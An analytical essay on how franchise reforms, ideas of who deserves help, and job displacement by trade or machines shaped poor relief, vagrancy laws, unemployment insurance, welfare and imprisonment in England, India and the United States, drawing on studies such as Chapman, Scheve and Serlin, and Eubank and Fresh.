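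Andersen and colleagues chose four countries to represent different types of welfare state, but four cases cannot establish how often a wider franchise reduces spending. Franchise extensions also differed in how much power they gave new voters. Prussia let nearly all adult men vote from 1849 but weighted their votes by the taxes they paid, so the wealthy kept control. Andersen and colleagues' argument about England has the same problem as Lindert's, because landowners gained power over relief at the same time as shopkeepers gained the vote.

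### What happened when landowners lost their extra votes

Lindert's suggestion and the disqualification rule both point to a more precise version of the common belief. Added voters tend to support more spending if they expect to receive more than they pay, counting indirect gains such as cheap labour or social peace, and to oppose it if they expect mainly to pay. The voters who matter are those who elect the body that sets relief. In 1867 Parliament gave many urban workers the vote in parliamentary elections, but property owners kept their extra votes in elections for the boards of guardians, which cut outdoor relief severely in the 1870s.

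The Local Government Act of 1894 ended this system. It gave each voter one vote in a parish, introduced a secret ballot, abolished the property qualification for guardians and removed the unelected magistrates. Chapman used the reform to test whether spending rises when the rich lose control. It applied everywhere at once, leaving no unreformed unions for comparison, so Chapman compared unequal unions with more equal ones. Poorer ratepayers gain most from higher spending where rich neighbours pay much of the tax.

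The study covers 225 rural unions from 1885 to 1905. To measure inequality, Chapman used the 1881 census to calculate the share of each union's domestic servants who worked for the 5 percent of households with the most servants, then divided the unions into three equally sized groups by this share. Spending rose in all three groups after 1894, but it rose more in the most unequal group than in the most equal one. The extra rise was 6 to 9 percent of the typical pre-reform level when spending is measured per head, and 9 to 18 percent when it is measured against the value of taxable property. The middle group had a similar extra rise, so the presence of a local elite may have mattered more than its exact wealth.

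Spending in the most equal unions also rose, by 9 to 23 percent, but the reform may not have caused this, because other things changed in those years too. The extra rise in unequal unions is better evidence, though these unions clustered in the east and south-east and tended to have good grain land, which could also explain the rise. Chapman found similar results after allowing for different responses on grain land and when comparing unions within regions that had both equal and unequal ones. Measures of inequality based on country houses and large estates gave smaller effects that were not always statistically significant.

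After the 1894 reform, 46 percent of guardians in a sample of 93 unions had not served before. In Stow, labourers won a majority in 1895, and weekly outdoor relief rose from £45 to £92 within a few weeks. Such majorities were unusual, because few labourers could spare the time to serve, and farmers dominated most rural boards both before and after the reform. In Brixworth, supporters of outdoor relief won most of the votes but less than a quarter of the seats, because each parish elected its own guardians. They still got the policy changed after some of the farmers joined them.

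Chapman thinks the extra money was not another wage subsidy, even though farmers were in charge. The number of people on outdoor relief did not become more seasonal after 1894, and the longer-term increase in spending seems to have gone to better provision inside workhouses, which was of little use to employers.

People on relief still could not vote in 1894, so recipients did not vote themselves more money. The reform gave more influence to people who might need relief later or whose relatives might need it. About 30 percent of people over 60 received relief in the course of a year, so a small ratepayer might need it in old age. Magistrates could also order people to support destitute relatives, so a poor family might save more from generous relief than it paid in rates.

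### Social spending after the poor could vote

Britain's social spending rose from 0.83 percent of GDP in 1890 to 1.39 percent in 1910, helped by the Liberal government's pensions. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30, and stopped disqualifying people who received relief. Social spending then rose from 1.42 percent of GDP in 1920 to 2.69 percent in 1930 and 4.80 percent in 1940, roughly as one would expect if spending grows once likely recipients can vote. Lindert (2004), in *Growing Public*, likewise concludes that the spread of democracy was pivotal to the rise of social spending.

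In other countries, giving poor men the vote was not enough to bring about redistribution. France gave all men the vote in 1848 but still spent only 0.81 percent of GDP in 1910. In the United States, where nearly all white men could vote by the mid-nineteenth century, the figure was 0.56 percent in both 1910 and 1930, before rising to 6.20 percent by 1940. Many French voters were landowning peasants who may have expected to pay more for relief than they would receive. That would fit the refined condition, but nobody has measured what French voters expected to pay and receive.

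The American jump came with the Depression, without any comparable change in who could vote. Lindert argues in a 2013 chapter that the Depression and the two world wars made people feel that anyone could fall into hardship. Such a shock can lead reluctant taxpayers to see themselves as likely recipients. He also credits governments' growing ability to collect taxes and run large programmes cheaply. Administration takes less than 3 percent of public pension budgets in rich countries today, far below its share of workhouse budgets.

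After the Second World War, governments moved from relief for the poor to pensions and insurance that covered nearly everyone, so many voters who paid for these benefits, such as shopkeepers, would also receive them. Social spending then grew much faster than it had when only the destitute qualified. But people who had earned more often received larger pensions, and Lindert finds that redistribution from rich to poor did not keep pace with that growth.

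## From punishing vagrancy to insuring unemployment

Voters' willingness to pay for people out of work depends partly on whom they blame. In 1531 Parliament ordered officers to whip able-bodied beggars, whereas by 1913 an unemployed British shipbuilder could draw seven shillings a week from an insurance fund. A common explanation is that taxpayers punished joblessness when they saw it as a personal fault and insured against it once they saw it as a product of the economy.

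Deservingness is the belief that a person is poor through no fault of their own and so has a claim to help. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that, besides fault, people consider whether a claimant seems grateful, has contributed in the past, belongs to their own group and badly needs help. *Who deserves what and why during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which reports a 2021 survey of Americans, found that these criteria helped predict support for welfare policies.

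For displaced workers, the argument is that when a machine or a slump puts many people out of work, including some whom everyone knew to be diligent, laziness stops being a believable explanation, and taxpayers then accept that they should help. But the public may go on blaming the workers, or may stop blaming them and still refuse to pay.

### Tudor punishments and Tudor relief

Between 1495 and 1604, Parliament repeatedly changed the penalties for able-bodied people who wandered or begged. The encyclopedia entry *Vagrancy Acts* lists most of them:

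- **1495:** three days and nights in the stocks on bread and water.
- **1531:** whipping "till his body be bloody", then return to the vagrant's birthplace or last place of work.
- **1535–36:** loss of part of the right ear for a second offence and hanging for a third.
- **1547:** branding and enslavement, for two years in the first instance.
- **1572:** flogging and boring of the ears.
- **1598:** whipping and return to the home parish.
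- **1604:** branding on the shoulder.

The statutes may make practice look harsher than it was. There is no evidence that anyone enforced the slavery law, for example, and Parliament repealed it about two years later.

A royal proclamation of 1530, quoted in History Today, called idleness "the mother and root of all vices", but the laws against vagrants also helped other poor people. The 1531 act licensed the old, sick and disabled to beg. The statute of 1535–36, *An Act for Punishment of sturdy Vagabonds and Beggars*, required local officials to support the "aged, poor and impotent" from voluntary alms and to keep healthy vagabonds at work. In 1572 Parliament introduced a local tax for poor relief, according to UK Parliament's *1572 Vagabonds Act*. Parliament passed the relief act of 1598 in the same session as a new vagrancy act, when grain was scarce and prices were high.

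Ideas about who deserved help explain this division fairly well. Parliament helped people who could not work and punished those it thought would not. It had more trouble with healthy people who wanted work and could not find any. The Poor Law acts of 1598 and 1601 created a duty to find them work, which implies that some were not idle by choice, but a man who left his parish to look for a job still risked a whipping. Fear may have mattered as much as blame. The Bodleian Libraries' guide to these laws mentions worries that vagrants would turn to violence or theft, and a government with such worries might punish wanderers whatever it thought of their character.

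Machines had almost nothing to do with Tudor vagrancy. UK Parliament attributes the rise in vagrancy to population growth and inflation. The population grew from about 2.8 million in 1541 to 4.1 million in 1601, and wages fell far behind prices. Contemporaries often blamed enclosure, most famously Thomas More, who wrote in 1516 that sheep were devouring men. Landlords did empty some villages in the Midlands by turning fields into sheep pasture, but the historian J. R. Wordie estimated that landowners enclosed only about 2 percent of England in the sixteenth century, compared with about 24 percent in the seventeenth. Enclosure therefore probably explains some local evictions but only a small part of the national problem.

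### American tramp laws

American states passed similar laws after the banking panic of 1873, which began a depression that lasted until 1879. Thousands of men travelled in search of work, many on freight trains. New Jersey passed a law against tramps in 1876, and most states had one by the end of the century. New Hampshire's law of 1878 defined a tramp as anyone who went from place to place begging or living on charity, and allowed sentences of up to fifteen months' hard labour in the state prison. Many of the laws exempted women, children and the blind, so legislators, like those in Tudor England, were punishing people they thought able to work.

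Francis Wayland, the dean of Yale Law School, told a meeting of charity officials in 1877 that the tramp was an "utterly depraved savage". The country was in the fourth year of a depression, and it should have been obvious that many travelling men could not find jobs. Evidently, a visible economic cause did not stop lawmakers, at least, from blaming the unemployed.

The depression explains most of this wandering better than machines do, but one prominent politician blamed machines. In December 1893, during the next depression, Governor Lorenzo Lewelling of Kansas told the police boards of the state's cities to stop treating jobless men as criminals. He had looked for work on the road as a young man. In his circular, he compared the tramp laws to Elizabethan whippings and argued that the "monopoly of labor saving machinery" had made more and more people superfluous. But the circular offered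 the men no money, and Lewelling lost office a year later.

### Indian traders who lost their work to the railway

The Yerukulas of southern India are a closer parallel to workers displaced by machines, because they lost much of their living to a new technology. In Madras, a province of British India, they used pack bullocks and donkeys to carry salt and grain between the coast and inland districts that carts could not reach. From the 1850s, roads and railways took over much of this trade. The famine of 1877 killed many of their cattle. In the 1880s a new salt policy let large companies sell through agents along the railway routes, while forest laws stopped the Yerukulas from gathering produce to barter.

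The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 allowed officials to declare a whole community criminal and to register and restrict its members, whether or not they had committed a crime. It first applied to northern India. A new version in 1911 covered all of British India, and officials listed the Yerukulas that year. Members of a listed community had to report to the police at night and needed a village headman's permission to enter or leave a village.

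From 1913 about 6,000 Yerukulas lived under guard at Stuartpuram, a settlement run for the government by the Salvation Army, a Christian missionary organisation. The land was poor, and local landlords opposed giving it to people whose labour they wanted. The settlement came to depend on a nearby tobacco factory, where by 1935 every available adult worked. The factory's manager wanted a 12-hour day and a 66-hour week, and the government exempted machine workers in tobacco factories from the legal limits on hours.

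In the first decade of the twentieth century, British administrators blamed their own government's earlier policies for destroying the livelihoods of several travelling communities, including the Yerukulas. They used this economic explanation to justify confinement rather than relief, reasoning that people without a livelihood would steal and that supervised wage work would cure them.

It is harder to show that the railway caused the listing. The Yerukulas also bred cattle, made mats and baskets, told fortunes and did casual work, so they had not lost every source of income. Famine, forest laws and salt policy hurt them as well, and half a century passed between the first railways and the listing. Crime figures do not explain the listing either, since the Yerukulas' share of convicted offenders in Madras was smaller than their share of the population.

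Old prejudice probably played a large part. Nahvi (2022) traces the stereotype that travelling communities were criminal to well before British rule. Himal Southasian's *From criminal savage to habitual offender* adds that officials listed communities that had resisted the British or local landlords. Separating the effects of lost trade and prejudice would require a comparison with travelling groups whose trade survived. Most of the surviving evidence about the Yerukulas comes from the administrators and missionaries who controlled them.

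### Does punishment follow the supply of labour?

In *Punishment and Social Structure* (1939), Georg Rusche and Otto Kirchheimer argued instead that the labour market shapes punishment more than crime or moral belief does. A state cannot enslave offenders without a slave economy, or profit from prison labour without manufacturing. When workers are scarce, it puts offenders to work because their labour is valuable. A surplus of workers lowers wages and leads to harsher punishments, since prison deters the poor only if it is worse than their lives outside, which is the same reasoning as less eligibility. On this account, complaints about idleness mostly justify punishments that labour market conditions already favour.

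The Tudor laws fit this account because a growing population was pushing wages down as penalties became more severe. But other vagrancy laws came from shortages of labour. In 1349, after plague had killed a large part of the English population, Edward III ordered able-bodied people to accept work at the old wages and forbade anyone to give alms to beggars who could work. In 1865, Mississippi planters wanted to keep the labour of people freed from slavery, and the state made it an offence for a Black adult to be without a job by the following January. Officials could hire out those who failed to pay the fine. Rusche and Kirchheimer's theory can explain both kinds of law, so it is hard to refute with selected examples.

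Statistical tests moderately support a link between surplus labour and punishment. Researchers had completed 44 studies of it by 1992. Taken together, those that followed places over time or examined individual cases linked surplus labour to larger prison populations and more prison admissions, independently of crime. It was still unclear how much of the effect worked through punitive beliefs among judges and the public.

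In *Punishment and Social Structure Revisited* (1988), Inverarity and McCart studied the United States from 1948 to 1984. They were more doubtful about the link between unemployment and imprisonment because earlier studies had not properly examined alternative explanations, and they argued that unemployment should matter less where workers do not compete in an open labour market. Michalowski and Carlson went further in *Unemployment, imprisonment, and social structures of accumulation* (1999), arguing that the link depends on the period, including the state's way of managing people the economy does not need. A state with unemployment benefits has an alternative to prison, so the important question is why states introduce them.

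### German imports and British votes

Britain before the First World War is a difficult case for Rusche and Kirchheimer, because foreign competition put people out of work and the government responded with insurance. In *The German Trade Shock and the Rise of the Neo-Welfare State*, Scheve and Serlin (2022) studied how imports from Germany affected jobs, votes and newspapers in England and Wales. These imports almost doubled between 1880 and 1910, while Britain kept free trade.

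No records show which places German goods harmed, so Scheve and Serlin estimated this from what each constituency produced. They used the 1881 census to sort workers into 94 industries, then calculated how much imports had risen per British worker in each industry. A constituency's exposure is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry. For example, according to Scheve and Serlin's online appendix, imports of cotton goods rose by about £17 per cotton worker between 1885 and 1910. Cotton goods would therefore add about £1.70 to the exposure of a constituency where a tenth of workers were in that industry.

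Scheve and Serlin then compared changes in more and less exposed constituencies, allowing industrial areas to have a different trend from the rest. The results show cause and effect only if the more exposed constituencies would otherwise have developed much like the less exposed ones.

An extra £1 of imports per worker raised the share of people recorded as vagrants by about 15 percent, from an average of 0.6 percent to about 0.7 percent. The estimate ranges from 8 to 45 percent depending on which other factors are included, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The share of workers in unskilled jobs rose by about 1.5 percent in relative terms, presumably because some skilled workers had to take casual labour. The census put "vagrants, unemployed" in a single category, so government statistics did not yet separate vagrancy from unemployment.

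Imports had no clear effect on elections before 1900. Between 1900 and 1910, an extra £1 of imports per worker lowered the Conservative share of the vote by about 2 percentage points, and the Liberals gained most. The result was similar when Scheve and Serlin compared only constituencies with the same earlier voting pattern, and when they allowed for American wheat imports, exports to Germany and trade union membership. Voting rights did not change in these years, so they cannot explain the shift.

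Voters harmed by imports were therefore moving towards the Liberals, who offered free trade and social reform, while some leading Conservatives offered tariffs. Liberal candidates in constituencies exposed to imports used "social reform", "poor law" and "labour exchange" more often in their election leaflets.

The effect was too small to explain the Liberal landslide of 1906. Exposure rose by about £0.72 in an average decade, which implies a Conservative loss of roughly 1.5 points, but the party's national vote share fell by about seven points between 1900 and 1906. Comparing constituencies cannot show whether the reforms would have passed without German competition.

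### From "vagrancy" to "unemployment" in the newspapers

To measure blame, Scheve and Serlin searched 480 newspapers from 1885 to 1910. They counted uses per issue of the neutral words "unemployment", "unemployed" and "employment", then subtracted uses of "vagrant", "pauper" and related words. An extra £1 of imports per worker raised this measure by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a unit of its typical variation). For 1900–1910 alone, the increase was about twice as large.

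This is weaker evidence than the election results. Newspapers in places with more people out of work would print "unemployment" more often even if opinions of vagrants had not changed. The count also includes "employment", a word with many ordinary uses. Scheve and Serlin found a similar shift with a list of terms chosen by a language-processing method, which helps with the second problem more than the first. But vagrancy was also rising in these places, so one might have expected the older words to become more common too.

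Even if attitudes changed, nobody knows how many votes changed as a result. Workers who feared for their jobs had reason to support insurance whatever they thought of tramps. People in places exposed to imports could also blame someone else. Conservative candidates there referred more often to immigrants, aliens and Jews. In 1905 a Conservative government had passed the Aliens Act, which mainly kept out Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe.

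National politicians used the new explanation openly. The economist William Beveridge, who helped design the Liberals' employment policies, attributed unemployment to technical change, fluctuations in industry and employers' need for spare workers in good times. He wrote that "the best and most regular of workmen" could lose their jobs. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, said in 1910 that the unemployed "are not responsible for the fluctuations in trade".

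### What the Liberals insured, and whom they still punished

The Liberal government passed a workmen's compensation act in 1906, old-age pensions in 1908, labour exchanges in 1909 and national insurance in 1911. Labour exchanges were public offices that matched workers with vacancies. Officials could also use them to test whether a man could find work, without first sending him to a workhouse.

The 1911 act introduced compulsory unemployment insurance for about 2.25 million workers, mainly in building, shipbuilding and engineering. Workers and employers each paid 2½ pence a week, and the state added a third of their combined contribution. An unemployed member could draw 7 shillings a week for up to 15 weeks in a year. This short-term benefit suited a shipbuilder waiting for the next order better than someone whose trade had disappeared. The act also left out cotton workers, although their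 industry was among those most exposed to German imports.

Insurance made it easier to avoid judging people's characters, since members had paid for their benefits. Winston Churchill, the minister who developed the scheme, thought that even a man sacked for drunkenness should receive them, and wrote that he disliked "mixing up moralities and mathematics". But the act disqualified workers for six weeks if they left a job without good reason or lost it through misconduct. The 1908 pensions act had already excluded people who had habitually failed to work, and Beveridge had suggested in 1906 that men he considered unemployable should lose their civil freedom in return for state support. The Vagrancy Act of 1824, which made begging and sleeping rough criminal offences, also remained in force.

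The new idea of unemployment therefore moved the boundary between the deserving and the undeserving without removing it. Regular workers in organised industries received insurance, while men without a steady job or home could still go to prison.

The Liberals also had a political reason to help the unemployed. They wanted to keep free trade, and the Conservatives were telling unemployed workers that tariffs would protect them. In 1910 the Labour politician Philip Snowden argued that supporters of free trade had to offer social reforms to stop workers from turning to tariffs. A government in this position compensates the people its policy harms so that it can keep the policy. A government that wants machines adopted might pay the workers they displace for the same reason.

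### Would a machine shift the blame as imports did?

Machines and imports can both put a good worker out of a job, so in principle both should reduce blame, and surveys suggest that they do. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) asked Americans about an imaginary worker who had lost a job to technology, a foreign worker or another American. Respondents blamed the worker less when the job went to technology or a foreign worker than when it went to another American, and this partly explained their support for unemployment benefits.

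In a 2018 survey, 3,100 people in Spain chose which of two imaginary unemployed people should have priority for a guaranteed income. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose someone who had lost a job to technology than someone dismissed for low productivity. Losing a job to offshoring, foreign products or bad management raised the likelihood by about the same amount. Respondents' choices had no consequences for them, and they knew exactly why each person was out of work.

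In practice, few people can tell whether a machine, a slump or poor management closed a particular workshop, and machines often remove jobs gradually. Critics can also shift from blaming workers for losing their jobs to blaming them for not finding new ones. In 1841 a royal commission on Britain's handloom weavers, who were competing with power looms, recommended warning them "to flee from the trade" and proposed no public support for those who stayed.

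Who is displaced may matter too. Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,916 Americans and found them less willing to give welfare assistance to university graduates than to other people, so the public might have less sympathy for graduates displaced by machines than for displaced factory workers.

A larger difference may be the opposition politicians fear. The Liberals had to compete with a party that promised to restrict imports. In a separate part of the Spanish survey, 48 percent of respondents wanted the government to stop a firm from replacing its staff with other workers in Spain. The share rose to 55 percent if the new workers were Portuguese and 57 percent if they were Chinese, but it did not clearly rise if robots replaced the staff. If few voters want to stop automation, its supporters have less reason to compensate displaced workers, even when nobody blames them for losing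 their jobs.

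## Race, welfare and prison in the United States after farm mechanisation

Taxpayers are also more willing to help people they see as part of their own group. Many of the workers who picked cotton by hand in the American South were Black, and from the late 1940s machines replaced them. The workers were not to blame, but the federal government, which had heavily subsidised the mechanisation of cotton farming, set up no programme for them. Over the following decades, many more Black families received welfare and many more Black men went to prison. Some scholars think both changes were ways of controlling a group that had begun to protest and vote. Others attribute them to poverty and rising crime.

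### How machines and farm policy emptied the cotton fields

In 1946, American farmers still picked nearly all their cotton by hand. International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical picker in 1948. Growers in California and Arizona adopted it quickly, and planters in the Mississippi Delta adopted it steadily through the 1950s. Farmers in the Southeast hardly used it before 1960 but then switched fast. Planters who owned a picker still needed workers earlier in the season, because until the late 1950s the best way to thin and weed cotton was by hand. Weedkillers later removed much of that work too.

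People who lived through mechanisation disagreed about whether farm machines had pushed anyone out. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered their arrival as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Planters in the Delta told researchers in the early 1950s that they had not displaced a single person.

Economists also disagreed about why hand picking declined. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline to higher factory wages, which drew workers away, and 21 percent to the machine. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reversed this result using better figures on the costs of hand and machine picking in 12 states from 1949 to 1964. Their simplest evidence is that real pay per hundred pounds picked fell by 31 percent, when it should have risen if workers had been leaving faster than growers wanted. Daily earnings may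 have fallen less, since cotton yields rose by 81 percent and people can probably pick faster in fuller fields.

In three of Grove and Heinicke's four calculations, the falling cost of machine picking accounts for between 47 and 65 percent of the yearly decline in hand-picked cotton, and wages outside farming account for almost none. The fourth gives 10 percent for machines and 26 percent for outside wages, but it relies on the implausible assumption that higher yields affected the supply of workers and not growers' demand for them. Higher yields also gave pickers more cotton to gather, which offset part of the decline. Once the calculations allow for this, the measured causes, excluding one government programme, together explain less than half of the decline. The evidence therefore supports Grove and Heinicke's claim that growers stopped needing workers more strongly than it supports any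 of their exact percentages.

The Soil Bank programme paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–58 and 1964. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, or 29 percent of the area planted two years earlier. Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand picking in the Soil Bank years was at least 14 percent lower than they would expect from other causes alone. The payments compensated growers for the lost crop, but hired pickers had less work.

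Congress had also doubled funding for agricultural research in 1946, which helped scientists and engineers mechanise every stage of cotton growing. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed. From the 1970s, by contrast, the government ran a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

Race alone can't explain this neglect, because white pickers got no special help either. Most Black pickers could not vote, and the planters, who had long opposed federal welfare, had powerful allies in Congress.

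### How much of the migration north the machine explains

In the 1950s, about 1.5 million more Black people left the South than moved there. Grove and Heinicke cite an estimate by Heinicke that the mechanical picker alone caused at most a quarter of the decade's migration, which would be at most about 375,000 of the 1.5 million. The Soil Bank may have added to this number, since several bad harvest seasons in a row could have persuaded a family to leave for good.

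Many others left for factory jobs or to escape segregation. The migration had started decades before the mechanical cotton picker and accelerated after 1940, when the war created jobs in northern and western cities. According to the economic historian Gavin Wright, jobs elsewhere pulled workers off the land in the 1940s, and the loss of farm work pushed them off in the 1950s.

The mechanical cotton picker could still have destroyed far more jobs than the migration figures suggest. Some displaced workers stayed put or moved to small southern towns, and others moved north years later. Migrants also tended to be better educated than those who stayed, so the people with the fewest other prospects may have remained in the poorest counties. The popular account that the machine filled the northern ghettos is therefore wrong about most of the people who moved there, and it omits many of the people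 the machine hurt most.

### Did riots or votes expand welfare?

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward included these displaced farm workers in a general theory of welfare. They argued that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder. Once order returns, governments cut relief and make it degrading so that people will accept low-paid work. The expansion resembles the temporary concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and the later cuts serve the same purpose as less eligibility.

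The main American welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), gave cash mostly to single mothers. According to Piven and Cloward, mechanisation left many Black southerners without work in the 1950s, first in the countryside and then in the cities, but the number of families on AFDC grew by only about 17 percent in that decade. The number more than doubled between the end of 1960 and early 1969, and 71 percent of that growth came after 1964, when riots were spreading through American cities. They concluded that poverty could not have caused the sudden growth, because it had existed for years.

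Pluralists, who see policy as the outcome of competition between organised groups, explain the same growth differently. They argue that protest succeeds when it wins sympathy, allies in government and votes. Black voters had become important to the Democratic Party in several large northern states, so Democrats had an ordinary electoral reason to help them. The Supreme Court also contributed in 1968 and 1969 by striking down rules that states had used to keep poor families off welfare, such as refusing aid to a mother who had a relationship with a man or had recently moved to the state.

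Piven and Cloward's prediction that governments withdraw relief once order returns has a mixed record. Inflation eroded AFDC payments from the early 1970s, and in 1996 Congress replaced the programme with time-limited aid and stricter work requirements. But the number of recipients stayed high after the riots and did not peak until 1994, and Congress replaced the programme only about 25 years after order returned.

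### Welfare and prison as responses to the same unrest

Imprisonment offers a way to test the two theories. A government trying to win over a group of protesters has little reason to imprison more of them, but one that mainly wants order might use both welfare and prison. It could use both in the same neighbourhood, since AFDC went mostly to women and children and most prisoners are men.

*The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (Fording 2001) compared welfare recipient rates, imprisonment rates and Black political violence across American states in the 1960s and 1970s. The results gave much support to the view that states were trying to control unrest. Fording had argued in 1997 that the effect of violence on welfare depended on the electoral setting, including whether Black residents could vote. If so, officials may have been more willing to respond to unrest with welfare when the people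 involved could also vote, which means that riots and votes were not entirely separate explanations.

An important limitation of Fording's comparison is that riots broke out mostly in large cities, where poverty, crime and Black political organisation were often growing at the same time. A state that expanded welfare to please voters and imprisoned more people because crime was rising could look much like one that did both to restore order.

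Nationally, welfare grew before imprisonment did. The United States held around 150 prisoners per 100,000 people for most of the twentieth century, and that rate began to climb only around 1970, according to *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* (2025). By 2000 it had quintupled, and more than two million people were behind bars. *Repression and Crime Control* (2008) describes massive repression that followed the riots and did not ease when they stopped. It raises the possibility that the imprisonment of Black Americans, which accelerated after 1980, continued this repression under the name of crime control. That would explain why imprisonment lagged behind the riots, but a response that can come more than a decade after the threat is very difficult to distinguish from a response to something else.

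### Prison admissions after the Voting Rights Act

Gaining the vote may itself have provoked repression of Black people. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the literacy tests that southern states had used to stop Black people from voting. Section 5 of the act also required places with a record of such practices to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. In *Enfranchisement and Incarceration after the 1965 Voting Rights Act*, Eubank and Fresh (2022) asked whether states covered by Section 5 then began to send more Black people to prison.

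Eubank and Fresh collected prison admissions by race from about 1940 to 1985 for 18 states that had once had segregation laws. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act covered seven of them: Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia. They compared the change in admissions in these states with the change in the other eleven. In an invented example, if yearly admissions per 100,000 Black residents rose from 100 to 180 in the covered states and from 130 to 155 in the others, the estimated effect of Section 5 would be 80 minus 25, or 55.

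The actual estimate is also about 55, comparing the years before 1965 with those after 1975. This is large relative to the average rate of 134 across all the states and years. The gap between Black and white admission rates widened by about 50, compared with an average gap of 94. Admissions in the two groups of states had followed similar trends before 1965. After the act passed, they grew faster in the covered states, with no immediate jump.

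The result depends on a small number of states, and Eubank and Fresh estimated the figures for some missing years. It loses statistical significance if they drop a few of the most influential observations, but they would have to drop at least 19 percent of the data to reverse its direction. They also did not adjust for crime rates. Police decide which crimes to record, and the act may have changed how they worked, so adjusting for recorded crime could hide part of the effect. This choice is reasonable, but it means that crime may simply have risen faster in the covered states.

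Farm mechanisation could also have affected the comparison. Six of the seven covered states were major cotton producers, and growers in most of them switched rapidly to machines in the early 1960s, just before the Voting Rights Act passed. Eubank and Fresh control for the share of people living in urban areas and for permanent differences between states, but not for the sudden loss of farm work. Some of the extra prisoners may have been displaced workers or their sons, whom the state would have imprisoned even without the act.

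Eubank and Fresh suggest two ways the act could have caused the increase. White politicians may have used prison to reduce the number of Black voters, since southern states did not let prisoners vote. Or white police officers, judges and voters may have become harsher because they felt their status was threatened. Eubank and Fresh find the second explanation more likely, partly because states would have had to imprison a great many people to change election results, but they have no direct evidence of motives.

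### Rising crime and Black support for tougher laws

Crime was a serious danger in many Black neighbourhoods. *Lethal Violence and the Racialized Failure of the American State* reports that Black men were murdered at a rate of 72.9 per 100,000 in the early 1970s, ten times the rate for white men. Black Americans shared the fear of crime, which is hard to explain if white politicians invented it.

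In the early 1960s, New York State passed a law that emphasised treatment for drug addicts. In 1973, under Governor Nelson Rockefeller, the state introduced some of the harshest drug sentences in the country. Fortner (2013), in *The Carceral State and the Crucible of Black Politics*, argues that middle-class residents of Harlem, a largely Black district of New York City, played a crucial role in this change. In his account, these Black residents were worried about their safety, their children and the value of their homes.

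Fortner argues that white backlash explains the New York laws poorly. Rockefeller had been a liberal on civil rights, and the laws passed several years after the worst riots. In a 1970 survey of New York voters, 33 percent of non-white respondents named drugs and crime as major issues, compared with 18 percent of all respondents. Irish Americans were more worried about student protests.

Fortner's evidence that many people in Harlem wanted tougher laws is stronger than his evidence that their wishes decided what the state did. Most New York legislators answered to white voters. Other scholars, whom Eubank and Fresh cite, argue that white politicians adopted the punishments that Black communities asked for but ignored their requests for social programmes.

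National surveys support parts of both accounts. *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* combines 176 polls taken between 1955 and 2014, covering nearly 300,000 people. Black respondents were generally more anxious about crime than white ones but less punitive. Both groups grew more punitive from the 1960s until the 1980s or 1990s. The gap between them also widened in the 1960s and 1970s, and the study's preferred explanation for this is white backlash.

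Backlash explains the overall trend less well. White support for harsh punishment peaked about 25 years after racial protests and riots did, and it followed the crime rate much more closely. In the House of Representatives, punitive voting by non-Black members roughly doubled in the southern and western states that backed Barry Goldwater, a conservative opponent of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, but it also rose by about 84 percent in five of the most liberal states.

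For Eubank and Fresh, the important question is whether new Black voters wanted harsher punishment than the white voters who already had power. Polls from the 1960s suggest that they did not, and neither did middle-class Black respondents. Black demands for tougher laws may therefore help to explain New York's 1973 drug laws, but they probably do not explain why prison admissions rose faster in Alabama than in Tennessee after 1965.

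### From the cotton fields to the prison boom

The prison boom was not a direct response to farm mechanisation. Few American prisoners at the end of the century could have lost a cotton-picking job themselves, since a man who was 25 when his employer bought a cotton picker in 1960 was 55 in 1990. Some were children or grandchildren of displaced workers, but many came from families who had moved north before the machine arrived or had never picked cotton.

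The sociologist Bruce Western attributes the prison boom partly to a later loss of work, the collapse of urban job markets for unskilled men in the 1970s, along with rising crime and white reaction to the upheavals of the 1960s. Fortner draws on the sociologist William Julius Wilson to describe how job losses could have contributed. New technology, factory closures and the movement of jobs to the suburbs left some neighbourhoods with very few working adults. Churches, businesses and clubs then declined, and with them much of the informal supervision that had kept crime down. As crime rose, people living nearby demanded protection.

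On this account, displacement could lead to mass imprisonment even if no official set out to control the displaced. But technology was only one reason for the loss of urban jobs, and rising crime did not automatically lead to more imprisonment, since legislators and judges still had to choose longer sentences over other responses. Western found that crime helps explain why poor men were more likely to be in prison at any given time, but that crime and imprisonment rates were only weakly related over the years.

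*Historical Contingencies Explaining Mass Incarceration* (2015) finds that most of the factors that best explained differences in imprisonment between states during the prison boom lost their explanatory power once imprisonment levelled off, but race remained important.

### Why the vote brought Black southerners so little redistribution

In England, a wider franchise tended to raise relief spending when the new voters expected to benefit and could elect the body that set the spending. Black southerners often met only the first condition. They were poorer than white southerners and gained the vote after 1965, but in most places white voters still outnumbered them and elected the officials who controlled welfare and prisons.

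Eubank and Fresh found some evidence from counties in Alabama, Georgia and Tennessee that local Black political power may have limited imprisonment. Where Black people were a minority, Black prison admissions rose more under Section 5 the larger their share of the population. The rise was smaller where they were a majority and could hope to control local government. Counties with Black elected officials also sent fewer Black people to prison than those without. The samples are small, and only two counties outside Section 5 had Black majorities, so the difference could be due to chance. But it is consistent with Facchini, Knight and Testa (2020), who found that Black arrest rates fell after the Voting Rights Act, mainly in rural counties with large Black populations and elected sheriffs.

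State welfare policy, which a local majority could not control, became less generous. *The Electoral Determinants of State Welfare Effort in the U.S. South, 1960–2008* (2016) finds that southern states where more Black people registered to vote did less to relieve poverty. In the years just after 1965, this effect was weaker where Democrats governed but faced strong Republican competition, presumably because they needed poor people's votes. Democrats who were sure of winning could ignore those votes and avoid offending white taxpayers.

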